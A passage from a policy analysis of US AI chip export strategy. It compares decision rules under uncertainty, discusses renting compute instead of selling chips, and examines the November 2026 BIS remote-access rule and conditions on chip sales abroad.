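The figure of 28 comes from the odds at which denial and diffusion are equally good. At those odds, p = 5/11, each is worth about 53.6 points. Conditional access has its best chance of being the top strategy there, because at any other odds either denial or diffusion is worth more. It reaches 53.6 only if it scores at least 28 in the superweapon world. If it scores less, it doesn't have the highest expected value at any odds.

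If conditional access scores between 20 and 28 points in the superweapon world, minimax regret favours it even though no estimate of the odds would give it the highest expected value. Suppose it scores 25 there and 75 in the other world. A government could instead choose at random, with a 30% chance of denial and a 70% chance of diffusion. It would then average 28 points in the superweapon world, which is better than conditional access, and the same 75 in the other. Officials who prefer a compromise because it has the smallest regret should check whether it also has the highest expected value at some odds they could believe.

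In the argument about chips, the table also lets officials ask whether leaks would push the score for conditional access below 50, 40 or 28 points, rather than whether conditional access is a good idea in general. Inspectors can find out more about leaks than anyone can about the odds of a superweapon.

### Objections to the rules

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is. In the version with leaks, it leads to denial even if the chance of a superweapon world is one in a hundred. At those odds, denial has an expected value of about 40 and diffusion about 89. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, concludes that decisions under this rule are often too conservative.

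Supporters of maximin can reply that a country may never recover from some losses, and that a good average doesn't help a country that gets only one try. They can also limit the rule to worlds that officials consider plausible enough to plan for. But deciding which worlds are plausible requires a judgement about likelihood, which maximin otherwise avoids.

Maximin also depends on comparing scores between worlds, which is harder than comparing them within one. Suppose officials decide that a superweapon world would be more dangerous whatever they did, and take 50 points off every score in it. Denial now scores 20 there, diffusion −40 and conditional access 5. The gaps between the strategies stay the same, so the regrets and the break-even odds don't change. But the lowest scores do, so the choice under maximin moves from conditional access to denial. An official who uses maximin has to be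 able to say whether a score of 55 in one world is as good as a score of 55 in the other.

A more serious problem is that the stakes may be much larger in the superweapon world. If a superweapon would decide whether a country survives, the gaps between strategies in that world should perhaps be ten times as large. Denial would then score 700, conditional access 550 and diffusion 100. Conditional access would have the highest expected value only for p between about 0.03 and 0.19, and denial would have the highest above 0.19. Minimax regret would also favour denial, whose largest regret would be 50, compared with 150 for conditional access and 600 for diffusion.

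This is a version of a common argument that Sarma and colleagues discuss: governments should plan for advanced AI to arrive soon because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They also present the case against it, which is that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, and that the downsides of precaution are easy to underrate because they are spread out, arrive late, and include innovations never pursued, which nobody can count. They would look for actions that have value across scenarios instead of choosing a side.

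That advice works well for the original scores but less well for the larger stakes, where conditional access would give up 150 points where they matter most. The officials would have to argue about the size of the loss as well as the odds. At p = 0.2, an official who thinks the stakes are ten times as large should still want denial, while a colleague who accepts the original table would prefer diffusion.

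Minimax regret has a different weakness: its choice depends on which strategies are being compared. Suppose a government compares only denial and diffusion. Denial's largest regret is 50 and diffusion's is 60, so the government chooses denial. Then someone proposes selling to everybody, including the rival, and scores this open sale at 0 in the superweapon world and 115 in the general-purpose technology world. This raises the best available score in the second world from 90 to 115, which adds 25 points to the regret of both original strategies there.

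| Strategy | Regret, superweapon world | Regret, general-purpose world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Diffusion | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Open sale | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The government now chooses diffusion, even though it has learned nothing new about denial or diffusion and has rejected the added option that changed its choice. A company that wanted looser rules could exploit this by proposing an extreme option it didn't expect to win. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because adding a third option never changes how they rank the other two.

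One reply is that the change makes sense if open sale was available. Regret measures what a government gave up, and a government that could have had 115 points gave up more by choosing denial than one that could have had only 90. This defence fails if open sale was never possible, for example because the legislature would have blocked it. Officials should therefore include only options they could carry out, then repeat the calculation with each option removed in turn. If conditional access is included at its original scores, adding open sale raises its largest regret from 15 to 40, but that is still the lowest of any option. The choice between denial and diffusion depends much more on which options are listed.

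Satisficing avoids both problems, but someone has to set the standard. Conditional access is acceptable if the standard is 50 points, but no strategy is if it is 56. When several strategies pass, the rule also doesn't distinguish between one that barely passes and one that passes easily.

The most general objection is that the scores are as disputed as the odds. Two officials who can't agree whether p is 0.2 or 0.6 are unlikely to agree that denial is worth exactly 70 points. The score for limited chip sales to China can also depend on details that neither has considered, such as the supply of memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives an example involving Nvidia's H200 chip and its more powerful B200, which use the same type of memory. If manufacturers can't increase the supply of that memory, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. The United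 States would then lose more computing power than China gained. If manufacturers can make more memory, much of that loss disappears.

Arguing about scores instead of odds can still help, because some scores matter much more than others. Conditional access could fall from 75 points to 65 in the general-purpose technology world and still win under all the rules at p = 0.5, so officials needn't spend long on that figure and should spend more time on the strategy's score in the superweapon world. They can test the scores one at a time by hand when there are only two worlds and three strategies, but they need a computer when there are dozens of uncertain quantities.

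### Running thousands of futures

Exploratory modelling means running a model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each, without claiming that any one run is a forecast. In robust decision making, it is the next step after officials frame the problem.

The analysts run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with its own combination of assumptions. They then collect the runs in which a strategy missed its goals and look for what those runs have in common. Software can help by searching for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. Officials use the description to revise the strategy or invent a new one, and the analysts run everything again. They repeat this until the officials find each remaining failure either acceptable or too unlikely to worry about. The officials may also change the goals if they decide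 along the way that they framed the problem badly.

Robalino and Lempert used an early form of this method in 2000 to study climate policy. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, a combination of the two, and doing nothing. In their model, producers chose between energy technologies and learned about new ones from each other. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly costs would fall and how much harm climate change would do. They selected 1,611 futures that matched economic history from 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

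The tax alone and the combination did better than the other two strategies throughout. When climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, the tax alone was best, but only slightly better than the combination. Otherwise the combination was best, and often much better than the tax alone. Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search the inputs they hadn't yet examined for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and it found none.

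They reached this result by looking for a strategy with low regret over a wide range of futures, so they didn't have to agree on one probability for each future. Unlike strict minimax regret, this method didn't rely on the single worst case, so one freak run couldn't determine the result. Adding an extreme option can still change the regrets, but its effect is easier to see when it shows up across hundreds of runs.

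A study of chip policy could work in the same way. Suppose analysts test conditional access in 5,000 futures, varying how many chips leak, when a decisive AI system becomes possible, and when China can make enough advanced chips for itself. In this invented example, the strategy falls below 50 points in 900 futures. In almost all of these, more than a tenth of the chips leak and the decisive system becomes possible before China can make enough chips of its own. The timing matters because leaked chips add little once China can make plenty.

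Officials now know what to fix, and they might halt new shipments to any partner whose inspectors can't account for one chip in twenty. The analysts would run the 5,000 futures again and perhaps find only 300 failures. But they might also find new failures in the general-purpose technology world, where faulty inspections delay shipments to honest customers, who then turn to Chinese suppliers. The officials could then change the rule to allow a second inspection before shipments stop, and test the revised rule.

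RAND has argued that US national security agencies should plan around robustness and decision support instead of forecasting. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI in particular. It suggests two criteria for choosing what to fund when a government can't afford everything: value across many possible futures, and cheap protection against the worst ones. Staff who can trace chips would meet the first criterion. A contract clause that lets the supplier stop shipments might meet the second, since it costs little until someone uses it.

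Thousands of model runs can look more convincing than they are. If the model assumes that every leaked chip brings a rival closer to a decisive system by the same amount, all 5,000 futures contain that assumption, and running 50,000 wouldn't test it. The 2026 climate study handles a similar problem by keeping its competing theories separate. It averages over uncertain numbers within each theory, then uses minimax regret to compare policies across theories. Analysts of chip policy could likewise average over estimates of the scale of smuggling, for which customs records provide some evidence, and use minimax regret to compare strategies across the superweapon and general-purpose technology worlds.

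### The missing model of chip policy

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a model that tests chip strategies across many futures in this way, though some studies cover parts of the problem.

In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimate how different US export policies would affect American and Chinese computing power. If the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China that year. If it approved sales of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips designed for China, it would obtain less than four times as much. The journalist Karen Freifeld reports that in the worst of their nine scenarios, the United States also allows exports of comparable chips from other American companies, and China could gain more computing power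 than the United States in 2026.

These estimates would be useful inputs for a larger model, because they connect a policy to a quantity that matters whether AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. But the nine scenarios cover different export strategies, and they don't show how each strategy would perform in each of those worlds. The estimates also don't show what the advantage is worth. A drop in the advantage from 31 times to four might lose the contest if AI is a superweapon and rivals are close to a decisive system. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the drop might matter less than which country's systems foreign hospitals and factories use.

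In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) study how governments and companies react to a policy. They have language models play these actors, give the models information from public records, and compare some of the resulting predictions with what happened. One of their cases is the American chip controls of October 2022. Ten simulated actors, including the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and Chinese AI laboratories, made 270 attempts to persuade each other over ten rounds, and none changed anyone's position. In a version with 13 actors, one attempt in 370 succeeded.

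These tests don't show that real governments won't change their policies. The simulated actors could be influenced only by messages from one another, not by elections, new AI models or shortages. The real US government has both tightened and loosened its controls since 2022. The models may also have been trained on accounts of events after 2022, so it is hard to treat their answers as forecasts. On the benchmark's main tests, a single model that assessed the whole policy and all the actors together was better at predicting who would gain or lose than separate models playing one actor each.

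*GPS-Bench* could still help with part of the missing model, since a strategy's score depends on how others respond. But it predicts the effects of a given policy without searching for conditions that would make it fail, or revising the policy and trying again.

One project proposal is meant to fill this gap for AI governance as a whole. It calls for an open-source model that uses existing exploratory modelling software to generate tens of thousands of futures, with documentation for policy analysts who don't program. Think tanks could then adapt the model to test their own plans. A more ambitious version would set up a consultancy to build a custom model with each client, and a third version would create a new think tank around the method. Analysts would combine the model with signposts, which are events they agree in advance to watch for, each with a prepared change of plan.

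The proposal uses a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to show why a few written scenarios may not be enough. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might destroy its factories, keep them running under military protection, or lose them intact. The United States might or might not have built its own factories by then, and it might or might not have stockpiled chips. The Dutch government might or might not agree to further controls on chipmaking machines. Three outcomes for TSMC's factories and two for each of the other three questions give 24 combinations, not counting uncertainty about what kind of technology AI is.

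Building such a model would take money and skilled people, and think tanks might not have time to use it. The signposts might also come too late, because governments and companies keep the most important developments secret. If think tanks all adapt the same model and it omits something important, they could also all be unprepared for the same event. Think tanks that work separately tend to make different mistakes, so one may be prepared for an event that the others missed.

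## Renting computing power instead of selling chips

With the previous section's invented scores, conditional access could have the highest expected value only if it scored more than 28 points in the superweapon world. Its score there depends largely on how much computing power reaches the rival anyway. Renting is one way to limit that. The owner keeps the chips and sells time on them through remote access, meaning that customers use the chips over a network, in a data centre that someone else owns. A government can allow rentals to partners, to the rival, or to both.

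### What the customer gets and what the owner keeps

Suppose an AI company rents 1,000 chips for six months. The owner reserves the chips and gives the company an account. The company's engineers log in from their own offices, upload a program and a large body of text, and start training. The chips process the text and adjust the model's weights. Every few hours, the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a broken machine won't ruin weeks of work. After training, the company can run the model on the rented chips, or copy the weights to its own machines and stop using the rented ones.

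A company that rents out computing power keeps the chips and can switch off a customer's account. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and how much data passes in and out, but it may know little about what the customer is doing. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical means to do so.

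The customer keeps whatever it has copied out and what its engineers have learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which the customer can copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes.

For most AI work, renting chips is about as good as owning them. Tan thinks rented chips are more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. Armed forces still need physical possession of chips for autonomous weapons and some decisions in battle. A government that bans chip sales to a rival but allows unlimited rentals therefore denies it little.

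Renting chips is different from co-location, in which a data centre leases out floor space, power and cooling and the customer brings its own servers. A Chinese company that used co-location in Malaysia would own the chips, and the United States has required a licence for that since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports May 2026 guidance confirming that the requirement applies to Chinese-owned subsidiaries wherever they operate. Until November 2026, though, such a subsidiary could apparently rent the same chips without a licence.

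### Where the chips are

The supplying government's control over rented computing power depends on where the data center is and who runs it. When the United States is the supplier, there are three main arrangements.

| | In the United States | Abroad, run by a US company | Abroad, run by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service | The company, under US law | The company, if the host state doesn't interfere | The foreign operator |
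| What Washington can do if the operator refuses | Take it to court at home | Act against the parent company at home | Withhold future chips and penalise the operator |
| What Washington can learn about customers | Most | Less, and it depends partly on the host's law | Mainly what the operator reports |
| What the host state gains | Nothing, as its users rent from abroad | Investment and computing power nearby | The same, plus control over the chips |

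The first arrangement gives the US government the most control and partners the least. A ministry in Jakarta that rents chips in Virginia must send its data to the United States, and the US government can end the service.

A US company's data centre in Malaysia is a compromise. The company can close accounts from its headquarters, but Malaysian police and courts have authority over the site, so there is still the risk of seizure that worries supporters of strict controls.

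When a foreign company owns the chips, it decides whether to cut off a customer, and Washington can only pressure it to do so. That pressure may be strong, because the company will need newer chips within a few years to stay in business. But if the customer is its largest, the company may prefer to keep the customer and look for chips elsewhere.

Chinese firms seem to favour data centres in other countries over those in the United States. According to Tan, this is because they know Washington has more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence at home. Data centres in the United States may therefore suit Washington best but attract the fewest Chinese firms, the customers it most wants to watch.

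### The case for renting to China

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from sales to China of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Supporters said the sales earned money and kept China dependent on American technology. A few days later RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that renting would bring much the same benefits without giving up control.

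Once a chip is sold, the seller can't get it back and doesn't know who is using it. A cloud company that rents out computing power keeps the chips, so it can cut off access at any stage if relations worsen or a threat appears. It can also check its customers for links to the Chinese armed forces, and RAND thinks a renter would find it much harder than a buyer to pass the computing power on to someone else.

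Renting also gives the supplier more chances to bargain. A renter has to come back each time its contract ends, while a buyer comes back only when its chips need replacing, which is every three or four years according to RAND. American companies also earn money twice, because Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which then rents them out.

The bargaining argument depends on short contracts. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. A customer with a seven-year contract comes back less often than one that buys new chips every four years. A government that wanted frequent renewals would have to require short contracts, and banks might then be less willing to finance a data centre whose main customer could leave after a year.

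Those who want to limit rentals also dispute the revenue argument. Nvidia says that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology, but they reply that it helps Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones, and perhaps undercut them. If they are right, chipmakers and cloud companies gain from the rentals while AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic lose.

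### What Chinese companies have rented

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. According to Tan, who cites the report, the company was training AI systems for finance and science. A month later the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

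Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. In May 2026 Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal under US law, even when the chips were in the United States.

These cases show plenty of demand, but they aren't a fair test of RAND's proposal, which wanted American cloud companies to keep the chips and do the checking. INF Tech and Tencent used data centres in third countries, and Tencent's provider was Japanese. No American company owned the chips in either case, so the US government couldn't have told one to cut off the service.

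### What a cut-off can't take back

Cutting off a customer stops it from using the rented chips, but doesn't delete a model it has already copied. Suppose a company owns 2,000 chips and rents 10,000 similar ones for a 100-day training run. If it copies the finished model before the provider cuts it off on day 101, it can still run the model on its own chips.

An earlier cut-off does more, but less than one might expect, because the company still has its checkpoints. On day 80 it has a fifth of the work left to do. Its own chips are a fifth as many, so they need 100 days to finish, and the model arrives 80 days late. On day 20, with four-fifths of the work left, the same cut-off would delay the model by 320 days. (This assumes that the model fits on the smaller cluster, which it may not.)

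In a superweapon world, the owner has to recognise a dangerous training run early, which is hard to reconcile with cloud companies' practice of not looking at what customers run. An owner can see that one customer has kept 10,000 chips busy day and night for three weeks, but it can't tell from that alone whether the customer is training a frontier model or running a popular chatbot.

After the cut-off, the company can also run only a sixth as many copies of a finished model, because it has 2,000 chips instead of 12,000. This limit would matter much more if the danger came from thousands of copies doing AI research at once, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, than if one copy were enough to design a cyberweapon.

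If advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, cutting off access to rented chips mostly hurts ordinary users. A Chinese bank that runs its customer service model on rented chips would lose the service the same day. The bank's managers and regulators know this, so they have a reason to keep important services on Chinese chips even while the rented ones are cheaper or better.

Tan thinks a government can cut off China's access to rented computing power only once. As with a ban on chip sales, doing it too early could push China towards its own chips and use up the leverage for a small gain. RAND describes the leverage as constant, which seems to contradict Tan, but RAND is describing action against individual customers, while Tan is describing a cutoff of the whole country, which can't be repeated every year. A cloud company can close the account of one customer that works for the Chinese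 army, then do the same to another customer next year.

Even the threat of a cut-off becomes less effective if repeated often enough. A customer that expects a cut-off will save its checkpoints elsewhere, sign up with a second provider and buy whatever Chinese chips it can get. To keep the threat effective, a supplier should state in advance what would trigger a cut-off, so that customers who avoid those activities have less reason to prepare for one.

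Renting might also give the supplier information. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so hosting Chinese developers could show what they can build. It is unclear how much this information is worth, but its value affects whether a government should wait before acting. Chinese companies seem to have considered this too, since they prefer data centres in other countries.

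### Hidden customers and reluctant partners

Checking customers works only if the owner can find out who they are. Tan describes several ways to evade the checks. A customer can sign the contract through a shell company to hide who owns the business, and use a virtual private network, which routes a connection through another location, to hide where its engineers are. It can also split a large training run between clusters with different owners, so that none of them sees how big it is.

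RAND is probably right that hidden access is easier to stop than the use of a smuggled chip, because the owner can end the service as soon as it learns who is really using it. But hidden access is also easier to set up, since a front company in Singapore only needs to share its password with engineers in Shanghai, while a smuggler has to get heavy servers through customs.

Cloud companies do most of the work of checking customers, and it costs them money. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already short of resources to enforce the rules on physical chips. Its staff probably couldn't also review the ownership of every company that rents a few thousand chips in Johor or Jakarta.

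Partner states have other objections. If they only rent, they could be cut off just as China could, which the middle powers on Segal's list hope to avoid. If a Gulf government rents chips from an American company, its hospitals and ministries could lose service because of a dispute about oil, whereas it can keep using chips it owns.

States that host data centres also earn money from Chinese tenants. Tan expects the market in Southeast Asia to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and American cloud companies are investing over $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. American rules about who may rent there would cost the hosts revenue and extend US authority to buildings on their soil. If checking tenants becomes expensive enough, foreign operators may switch to Chinese chips. They can't easily do so yet because China has too few to export many, but switching will become more realistic as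 Chinese production grows.

### The rule of November 2026

US rules changed on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects public comments until mid-January 2027. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Following a presidential order, the text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", though it applies to ordinary AI chips and models.

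Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a list of restricted places. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so computing power rented by a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would count towards the threshold.

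The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for Thai customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, that change counts as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Sellers have to warn their customers of this, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

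The rule is also meant to deal with hidden customers. A chip seller must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, officials will presume that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sums up the obligation as knowing your customer's customer.

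Sometimes the seller must also consider whom its customers serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a passage in the rule's introduction about customers from unrestricted countries who train AI models for companies from restricted ones, or provide models to them. A start-up in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its model to a Chinese retailer might fall under it. This closes an obvious loophole, but it could also make sellers wary of honest customers who do some business with China.

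BIS will consider licence applications case by case. A supplier doesn't need a licence if the Chinese customer uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must still report the arrangement. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate content, so it relies on somebody checking that a customer who rents 5,000 chips to rank videos doesn't also use them to train a language model.

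Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the text leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the text doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

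A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the rule's summary mentions only the five countries.

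That exemption applies to the licence for the five countries but not to the main provision on renting, which, as WilmerHale point out, has no exception for data centres run by American companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Tencent.

### Data centres in the United States

The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, although parts of it refer to data centres anywhere in the world. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The National Law Review article explains that moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas is none of these, so a Chinese company can still rent it without a licence under this rule. Tan says the same limit applies to BIS's powers in general, and that even a sale to the American subsidiary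 of a foreign company isn't an export if the chips stay in the United States.

A Chinese developer that loses its chips in Jakarta could therefore rent computing power in the United States instead. Six months before the rule came out, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to consider doing so. This is a loophole if the goal is to deny China computing power. But someone who accepts RAND's argument might be glad to see Chinese customers move to the United States, if they are willing to, because Washington can most easily watch them and cut them off there.

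### How BIS adds up the capacity

The threshold applies to the computing power that customers from restricted countries can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 chips stays below the threshold if its Chinese customers have access to only 500 H100s.

Operators can't avoid the licence requirement by spreading a rental over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator's sites in Johor and Jakarta each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese company. Each site alone provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if they are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

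If two unrelated operators each provided 400 chips, neither would exceed the threshold. A single training run would be harder to split between them because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the customer could train a different model at each site or run copies of a finished one. It is less clear what happens if the customer connects the two sites itself.

The wording also leaves some doubt about whether to combine the access of all companies from the restricted countries or count each company's separately. The rule's introduction refers in one place to companies from these countries and in another to "an entity" from one. WilmerHale add up the access that all such companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as capacity going to a single company. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rent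 5 million TPP, the operator needs a licence on WilmerHale's reading but perhaps not on Katten's, so a cautious operator will count all three together.

Small data centres can also fall under an older rule. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this has always covered data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A site with 600 H100s that rents 400 of them to a Chinese company is under 12 million TPP, but exporting the chips to it still requires a licence. BIS invites companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

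This reading surprised many people. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past rentals contestable. They could affect deals such as those of INF Tech and Tencent, which looked legal in May 2026. If either company was using more than half of its data centre, BIS would now say somebody should have applied for a licence before the chips arrived.

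### How much computing the threshold allows

Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each, or 334 B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States never enforced and has now formally repealed, would have let each customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

The amount of computing that about 750 H100s can do in a year can be estimated from the TPP of one chip. Dividing that TPP by 16, the bit length that developers have commonly used for training, gives about 990 trillion operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the estimate assumes they run at 40 per cent of their top speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds.

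750 chips × 990 trillion operations × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI has never published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, a frontier model it released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that stayed just under the threshold for a year could therefore do less than half that much computing.

The table uses the same assumptions for the two Chinese deals. It treats INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s, although they may be a different model.

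| Rental | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 750 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 43 × 10²⁵ |

Both deals are far above the threshold, so new ones like them would need a licence. Tan plays down the danger of INF Tech's rental, saying that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust an existing one) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models being trained in 2026. But on these assumptions, INF Tech could have matched GPT-4's estimated training compute in about four months, and Tencent in under three weeks.

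The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A customer renting 2,000 H100s for a single day would exceed it while doing very little computation, whereas one renting 700 for five years would stay under it and perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the estimate for GPT-4, though the resulting model might be badly out of date by then. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which lets the same H100s perform up to twice as many operations. Algorithms improve each year too, so a threshold that looks strict in 2026 will allow more capable models in 2028 unless BIS lowers it.

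### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce everything in the rule. Congress has given it authority over exports, and renting out a computer hasn't normally counted as an export. According to WilmerHale, BIS itself had pushed for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. An operator denied a licence could argue in court that BIS can't regulate remote access without such a law.

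That law would be the Remote Access Security Act. It would extend the legal definition of an export to include remote access, allow BIS to require cloud companies to verify their customers, and provide civil and criminal penalties. Unlike the November rule, it would cover data centres in the United States as well as abroad. It wouldn't ban any rentals by itself, since BIS would still have to write the regulations.

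The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House then passed a revised version, which has supporters in both parties and opponents in industry and foreign governments. The revised bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its two-year term, and the current term ends in early January 2027, so supporters may well have to start again.

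Tan suggests that the act could be useful even if BIS never used its new powers, because the United States could threaten restrictions to win concessions. If Chinese developers moved to American data centres, for example, Washington would not have to cut off their access at once but would have the legal power to do so later.

### Which rentals still work as a hedge

A rental works as a hedge if it earns money and goodwill in a general-purpose technology world and lets the supplier detect and stop a dangerous use in time to limit the damage in a superweapon world. Kinds of rental differ widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

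Small rentals to Chinese companies pass this test fairly well. Below 12 million TPP they need no licence, as long as Chinese customers don't take up more than half of the site. A hospital group in Shenzhen can rent 200 H100s in Malaysia to run a diagnostic model, and the operator gets paid, but 200 chips are too few to train a decisive system. The weak point is that a customer could combine many small rentals from unrelated operators. Each operator would see only its own share, so BIS would have to compare reports from several of them to notice.

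Large rentals abroad depend on how BIS uses its licences. If it refuses every application, the rule amounts to denial. If it approves most of them without conditions, the rule adds paperwork but changes little else since INF Tech and Tencent made their deals. A licence could be a real conditional option if it limited the contract to a year, required the operator to report long training runs, and named the uses that would end the service. BIS has said only that it will decide case by case.

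Such a licence would be more effective when an American company runs the data centre, because Washington can hold that company to its terms. Even this arrangement may not last, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by the president about restricting the data centres that US companies operate abroad, though it isn't clear what policy would follow.

Computing power rented out in the United States is the easiest to control, but the rules for it are currently the weakest. The government has authority over the operator and could have a customer cut off the same day. But the November rule doesn't require an American operator to check whether its customer is a front for a Chinese laboratory, or to report a large training run. Without these requirements, a rival could train a dangerous model in Texas and copy the weights before anyone investigated. The government could fix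 this with a less drastic measure than banning the rentals, such as requiring operators to verify any customer that uses more than 12 million TPP. It would probably need a law such as the Remote Access Security Act.

Renting remains mostly open to partner states. A Brazilian or Indonesian company that doesn't work for Chinese customers can rent as much computing power as it likes. Owning the chips has become harder. If a Malaysian company wants to build a data centre for Malaysian hospitals, its supplier needs a licence, while an American company building in Malaysia only needs to have its shipments reported. That steers five countries towards renting from American companies, which is good for control. It also gives a Malaysian minister who worries about depending on Washington a reason to consider buying from Huawei.

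In a superweapon world, that may be acceptable because fewer chips would be beyond Washington's reach. In a general-purpose technology world, it could be a serious mistake, since the countries that most want their own data centres are among the customers the United States would be trying to win. Renting suits partners that mainly want computing power, but the United States will have to offer chips on acceptable terms to those that want control over it.

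## Attaching conditions to chips sold abroad

A government that allows chips to be sold abroad can't rely on a cloud company to close the buyer's account later, so it has to get most of what it wants before the chips leave. It can cap the number of chips, allow only older models, charge a fee, or make the buyer check its own customers. It can also track the chips, set security standards for the building that houses them, or require a trusted firm to run the site.

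### What the conditions protect and cost

| Condition | Protection in a superweapon world | Cost in a general-purpose technology world | Enforcement after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | Limits the largest cluster the buyer can build | Lost sales, and resentment in countries with low caps | Only by limiting later shipments |
| Older chips | The buyer needs more chips and power for the same training run | Buyers may prefer a competitor's newer chips | None needed, as the chip stays slow |
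| Fee | Almost none | Higher prices for buyers or lower profits for the chipmaker | None needed, as the buyer has paid |
| Customer checks | Keep out known military users and front companies | Paperwork and delay | Depends on the owner's honesty |
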